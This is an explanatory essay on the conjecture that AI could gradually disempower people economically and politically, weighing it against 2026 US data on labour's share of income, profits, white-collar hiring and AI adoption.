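
The argument starts from the observation that the economy serves most people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. Markets supply coffee and medicine, but they have also supported human trafficking. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

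People keep the economy serving their interests partly through deliberate action, such as strikes, boycotts and votes, but Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on their work and spending matters more. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. Someone can reliably buy a coffee even if nobody cares about them, because they have money, and they mostly have money because somebody needs their work.

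It's hard to know how much people's good treatment depends on being needed. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, which suggests that being needed isn't the only reason people are treated well. But pensioners vote, and today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves, so this spending doesn't show what would happen to a whole population whose work nobody needed.

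Kulveit and colleagues think AI could then make people less necessary by replacing human thinking across nearly all kinds of work, so workers wouldn't be able to move to new tasks as they did after earlier waves of automation. Employers would also have reason to switch because they pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few equivalent obligations for AI. The process could start early. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which gives companies another reason to invest in AI translation.

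As people earned and spent less, their deliberate influence would weaken too. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, as would boycotts by people who were already spending very little. If most people refused to work for an industry, it could use AI instead.

A loss of human influence in one area could then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to lobby against restrictions, and weaker rules would let them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues don't think governments and markets will reliably correct each other, because a company can use the same channels of influence whether or not its aims are good for people.

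People's economic disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy, most of which could end up serving AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supplying people is no longer profitable. Absolute disempowerment requires much more than a fall in workers' share of income. People with a small share of a much larger economy would go hungry only if necessities became very expensive or a few people took nearly all of that share.

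### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare an economy run by AI to a state that relies on oil revenue. Some resource-rich countries remain poor or badly governed, a tendency economists call the "resource curse". A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, because it doesn't depend on taxing their work. Drago and Laine argue that AI would give governments and companies everywhere a similar source of income.

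Suppose a government spends $150,000 educating a child, who later pays $500,000 more in tax as a result. Even a ruler who cared only about revenue would fund that education. If AI reduced the value of the person's work so much that the extra tax was only $50,000, the government would lose money on it. It might still fund the education because voters wanted it or because it cared about children, but it would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

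Kulveit and colleagues also compare an AI-funded state to an oil state, and they extend the comparison to the use of force. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or support a coup. Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace them, whereas AI might replace them and could also help a government detect protests before they started. An AI-funded state could therefore depend on its people even less than an oil state does.

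This is almost the opposite of the fiscal problem in Citrini's scenario, where most taxes fall on wages, so federal revenue drops 12% below official projections just as more people need support. A government could face both problems in turn if it first ran short of money and then made up the shortfall by taxing AI profits, after which it would no longer need its citizens' taxes.

### Objections and replies

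The simplest objection is that people would keep their legal claims even if nobody needed their work. Shareholders would still own their shares, and voters could still elect governments that taxed AI companies or gave everyone a share in them.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would only shift the burden onto the state. Governments now depend on citizens for taxes, but if most people lived on government payments, the state would have economic power over them instead. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted laws, advised politicians and ran public services. As for owners, they cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth.

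The aristocracy is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Many landowners stayed rich for generations after losing much of their influence, because the new elite kept enforcing property rights that it also relied on. AI-run organisations might respect human property for the same reason, though that reason would be weaker if they could enforce their own claims without human courts or police.

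The resource curse also has exceptions. Norway saves its oil revenue in a public fund, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes bad government and how far it only helps bad governments survive.

But Norway was already an established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still depends on its citizens' work and taxes. Alaska is part of a larger democracy whose economy needs workers. Both cases suggest that people can secure a share of new wealth while they still have power, but neither shows that they could keep it after their work lost its value. The Gulf monarchies share a lot of oil income through public jobs and services but give their citizens little say in government. A state that lived on AI revenue could do the same, leaving people comfortable but dependent on their rulers'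 goodwill.

AI might help people defend their interests. A trustworthy AI adviser could read a 2,000-page bill, explain how it would affect a particular voter and help millions organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and their proposals include AI delegates that would represent people and keep up with faster competitors.

But they don't think such help would be enough. Every AI system could follow its user's instructions faithfully while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want. If a company spends $10 million on AI lobbyists and its opponents can each afford $10 of computing, a million opponents would have to pool their money to match it. An honest AI could make this much easier to organize, but the opponents would be better off doing it early, while they still had money to contribute and politicians still needed their votes.

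Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would be hard, because growth could be rapid and services excellent even as people lost influence, and because countries that restricted AI might fall behind those that didn't. They therefore think that measures such as restricting AI's ownership of assets would mainly delay the process, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

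*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But a crash like Citrini's could cut off funding for new chips, and voters who had lost their jobs could block data centres long before they lost the power to do so. An interruption might only delay the outcome, but it would give people time to secure legal claims.

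There is little direct evidence either way. The closest thing to a test is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real-life use of language models for cases where relying on AI could distort people's view of reality or lead them to value judgments that aren't really their own. It connects these cases to Kulveit and colleagues' argument through competition. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, even though their results fit human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want.

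Conversations with a chatbot can show the first part of that process, but not whether a government treats citizens worse once it stops needing their taxes. Researchers could test that better by following countries or regions where AI profits have replaced wage taxes as the main source of public revenue. No country is close to that point yet.

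## What income and employment data show so far

The conjecture describes an economy that doesn't exist yet, but if it is right, some signs should appear early. Other economic changes could produce similar signs, so the details matter:

| Early sign | What the conjecture predicts | What rival explanations predict |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income falls | It falls fastest where firms use AI most, while productivity rises and prices fall | With growing market power or a burst of inflation, it also falls in industries that barely use AI, and prices outrun wages |
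| Pay falls in exposed occupations | Pay for work AI can do drops towards the cost of compute and stays there | After overhiring or a rise in interest rates, jobs and pay weaken across an industry and later recover |
| Income moves to owners of AI capital | Chip makers, data centres and AI developers gain most | Profits rise as much in oil, drugs and other industries |
| More people work for AI systems | AI systems direct or use a growing share of all work | A building boom creates jobs under human managers, which end when the building does |

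### Labour's share of American income

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The share held roughly steady between 60 and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). It was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

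Roughly two-thirds of the decline in the labour share since 2000 had happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. This estimate is based on the bureau's indexes of labour costs and prices, which imply a share of about 56% in 2017.

The share has dropped again since mid-2025, but that drop doesn't look much like automation either. Labour's share rises with hourly pay and falls when productivity or the price of output rises. The bureau's figures for the whole business sector show which of these changed:

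| | Year to second quarter of 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Up 4.3% | Up 3.5% |
| Output per hour | Up 2.1% | Up 2.1% |
| Price of output | Up 2.0% | Up 4.7% |
| Labour's share | Almost unchanged | Down about 3%, or 1.8 percentage points |

Productivity grew at the same rate in both years. If cheap machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should have sped up, and competition should have held prices down. Instead, prices rose much faster than pay, as they would if companies gained market power or if wages were slow to catch up with inflation.

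The third quarter fits the conjecture better. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). If business prices rose at about 2%, like prices across the economy, labour's share fell again, to about 52.4%. But quarterly productivity figures vary a lot. Over the full year to the third quarter, productivity growth was still 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

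### Problems with measuring the share

A second official measure is lower, with employees receiving 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. This measure covers the whole economy, including government and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. It also leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

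The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes the self-employed in the labour share, but it has to estimate how much of their income is pay. It assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If employees work 90% of the hours in an economy and receive 48% of its output, the bureau would credit the self-employed with another 5.3% of output, for a labour share of 53.3%. If the self-employed actually earned twice as much per hour as employees, the true share would be 58.7%. This could become a bigger problem if AI lets one person run a business that used to need ten, because most of that person's earnings would count as capital income.

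Depreciation also distorts labour's share. Suppose output is 100, wages are 53 and machines lose 15 in value over the year. Labour gets 53% of output but 62% of what remains after replacing worn-out machines. If companies switch to chips that go out of date quickly and depreciation rises to 20, labour's share of output is still 53%, but its share of the remainder rises to 66%. A fall in labour's share of output, the usual measure, can therefore overstate how much owners gain.

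Revisions can be as large as the changes people want to detect. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, used preliminary data to report a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. In June, the bureau's figure for that quarter was 53.7%. The 0.4-point difference is about as much as the share has fallen in an average year since 2000.

Employees' share of national income can recover after a long decline, as it has in Germany. It fell from about 72% in 2000 to less than two-thirds in 2007, but was back above 70% by 2024, according to the Federal Statistical Office. The German figure excludes depreciation and covers the whole economy, so its level isn't comparable with the American one, but its direction is. German companies can buy the same AI as American ones, so something specific to the United States, such as its corporate profits, probably explains much of the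 difference in direction.

### Who receives the rest

American companies' after-tax profits reached 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7% in late 2024 and 5.8% in 2000, according to Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*. Baker compares profits in several industries in 2019 and the second quarter of 2026:

| Industry | Rise in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
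| Computers and electronics | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |

The whole economy grew 53.5% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation. The computer and electronics category includes chipmakers, so part of this pattern fits the conjecture. But oil companies did better, and drug companies did about as well. AI developers can't account for much of the total, since Anthropic, one of the largest, made an operating loss in the third quarter.

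Owners of AI companies have become richer so far mainly through rising share prices, which profits don't capture. National income leaves out capital gains, so a rise in someone's shares from $1 billion to $3 billion adds nothing to the capital share. Wealth statistics include these gains but are rough. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a July 2026 speech that the richest tenth of American households held 59% of wealth (Federal Reserve, 2026). In November, he put it at nearly three-quarters, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*, a Taiwanese news digest (方, 2026). Wealth can't have shifted that much in four months, so the figures probably come from different measures.

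### Missing office jobs

Employment data provide stronger evidence that AI is having an effect. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and point to AI as a possible cause.

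Another possible cause is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists overhiring alongside streamlining and automation. Overhiring can explain why employment fell back to its old trend, but not why it fell 1.5 million below that trend, unless companies overcorrected.

However, the trend may be too high. The institute's Gad Levanon notes in a slide presentation, *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, that the working-age population has stopped growing. If there were 30 million white-collar jobs in early 2020, and we expected them to grow 1% a year instead of 1.5%, the estimate of missing jobs would fall by about a million.

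Finance, information and professional services began losing jobs in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out and interest rates had risen sharply. AI is therefore very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI is replacing. American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, according to 方. In all of 2025, they blamed it for 54,836. But they blamed AI for only 1,265 cuts in October, and its ability to replace staff can't have nearly disappeared in a single month. Employers also have a reason to blame AI, since it sounds better to investors than weak sales.

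If companies are mainly cutting back on hiring, the usual signs of trouble may not appear. For example, a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. New claims were at multi-decade lows in early December, according to International Business Times.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

A hiring slowdown should hurt people starting their careers first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for this effect in the payroll records of millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, then compared employment changes across age groups within the same firm.

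After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed ones. For example, if a firm employed 5% more young people in the least exposed jobs, it would have employed about 9% fewer in the most exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations did not show the same decline.

The comparison is within firms, so a bad year for particular companies can't explain this result. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it, a pattern we wouldn't expect from overhiring or interest rates. But companies that expect AI to improve might stop hiring juniors before it can do their work, so the result doesn't show that AI was already replacing them.

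Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found weaker signs of the same pattern in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They measured exposure to AI partly by what people used Claude for. Unemployment hadn't systematically risen among the most exposed workers. Young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this estimate was barely statistically significant.

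The best evidence that AI has had little effect so far comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and only 3 to 7% of such gains reached their pay. That would raise pay by 0.1 to 0.2%, too little for the study to detect.

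The Danish and American results can both be right. The Danish study mostly follows people who already had jobs, while the American studies suggest that the harm falls on people who don't get hired. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before AI agents could do software tasks that take a skilled person a day. They are good evidence that early chatbots had little effect, but not that current systems have little effect.

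In November, Barr said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had increased demand in some sectors, according to IANS's *US* (2026). But Reuters reports that Barr also saw signs that AI might already be a substitute for labour in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers".

### Pay, and work for AI systems

A fall in pay would fit the conjecture better than a fall in hiring, but there is little evidence that AI has lowered pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less. Real hourly pay across American business fell 0.1% in the year to the second quarter, but that figure covers all occupations, and inflation adequately explains the fall.

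Average pay in an occupation can even rise as firms hire fewer newcomers. Suppose a firm employs 50 junior programmers at $60,000 and 50 senior ones at $120,000, so average pay is $90,000. If the firm stops replacing juniors who leave and only 30 remain, average pay rises about 8%, to $97,500, even though nobody got a raise.

Official statistics can't show how many people work for AI systems, because they classify jobs by occupation and industry, not by who decides how the work is done. The few hundred listings on RentAHuman can't show this either. Levanon's slides report a shortage of blue-collar workers, as we would expect if data centres were drawing in electricians and builders. But the slides also report a major impact from immigration policy, and fewer immigrants would cause the same shortage.

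### How widely firms use AI

AI can affect national statistics only if enough firms use it for enough of their work. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share was 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to 方. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

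As a rough calculation, suppose the firms that use AI employ half of all workers, and AI saves 3% of those workers' time, as in Denmark. If the firms cut their wage bills by 3% and kept all the savings as profit, labour's share would fall by 0.8 points. That is nearly half of the latest year's drop, but a small part of the 11-point drop since 2000. AI agents may save more than 3%, but firms rarely turn all the time saved into job cuts, and competition would force them to pass on some of the savings.

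The picture is similar for productivity, which has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. In the second quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 1.7% while hours rose 0.3%. Hiring Lab (2026) suggests this trend could reflect greater efficiency, better allocation of workers or early effects of AI. Economists can't yet separate these explanations.

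So far, building data centres may have done as much for output as using AI has. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building them has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for so much investment because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $80 million of that buys foreign equipment, only $20 million adds directly to American output. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when he includes the extra spending by shareholders that the stock market boom encourages. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

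This kind of growth is also weak evidence for or against the conjecture. Construction raises demand for workers before the computers in the new buildings have replaced anyone. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, and that faster investment was one of the main reasons growth sped up. An economy moving toward full automation might grow this way, but so might one near the end of an ordinary investment boom.

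### Why current data can't settle the question

In several models of full automation, workers do well until quite late. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise almost sevenfold before they collapse, and labour's share of income can also rise while some essential tasks still need people. Healthy wages in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence against the conjecture.

A record-low labour share is weak evidence that labour's share will eventually approach zero, because market power, inflation and oil prices could also have produced it. Suppose someone gives that outcome a 30% chance and judges that a share below 53% today is 1.2 times as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't. They would raise their estimate only to 34%, and a much larger change would be hard to justify.

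Job and pay statistics also reflect only what firms have already found profitable to do. If the cost of replacing a worker halves every year, the data could look normal one year and very different two years later.

### What to measure

Labour's share of income would be more informative if agencies published it net of depreciation for each industry, alongside prices and productivity. Economists could then check whether labour's share was falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.

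A drop in pay would show up sooner among new hires than in the average for an occupation. Payroll companies already have the records to track new hires' pay by age, occupation and experience. If programmers with the same experience were offered 10% less each year while demand for software kept growing, AI would probably be holding down their pay.

Another useful measure would be the share of national income that goes to the owners of compute. Under full automation, that share would have to become very large, whatever happened to labour's share in the meantime. American GDP is about $33 trillion, so each percentage point is about $330 billion. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue equals about a fifth of a percentage point of GDP, and some of that revenue goes to workers and foreign suppliers. National accounts don't list income from compute separately, but agencies could estimate it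 from cloud companies' sales and the rental price of chips.

The cheapest way to improve data on work done for AI systems would be to ask, in existing labour surveys, whether software chooses a person's next task and what happens if they ignore it. Asking the same people again a year later would show whether those jobs were becoming more common or being replaced by robots.
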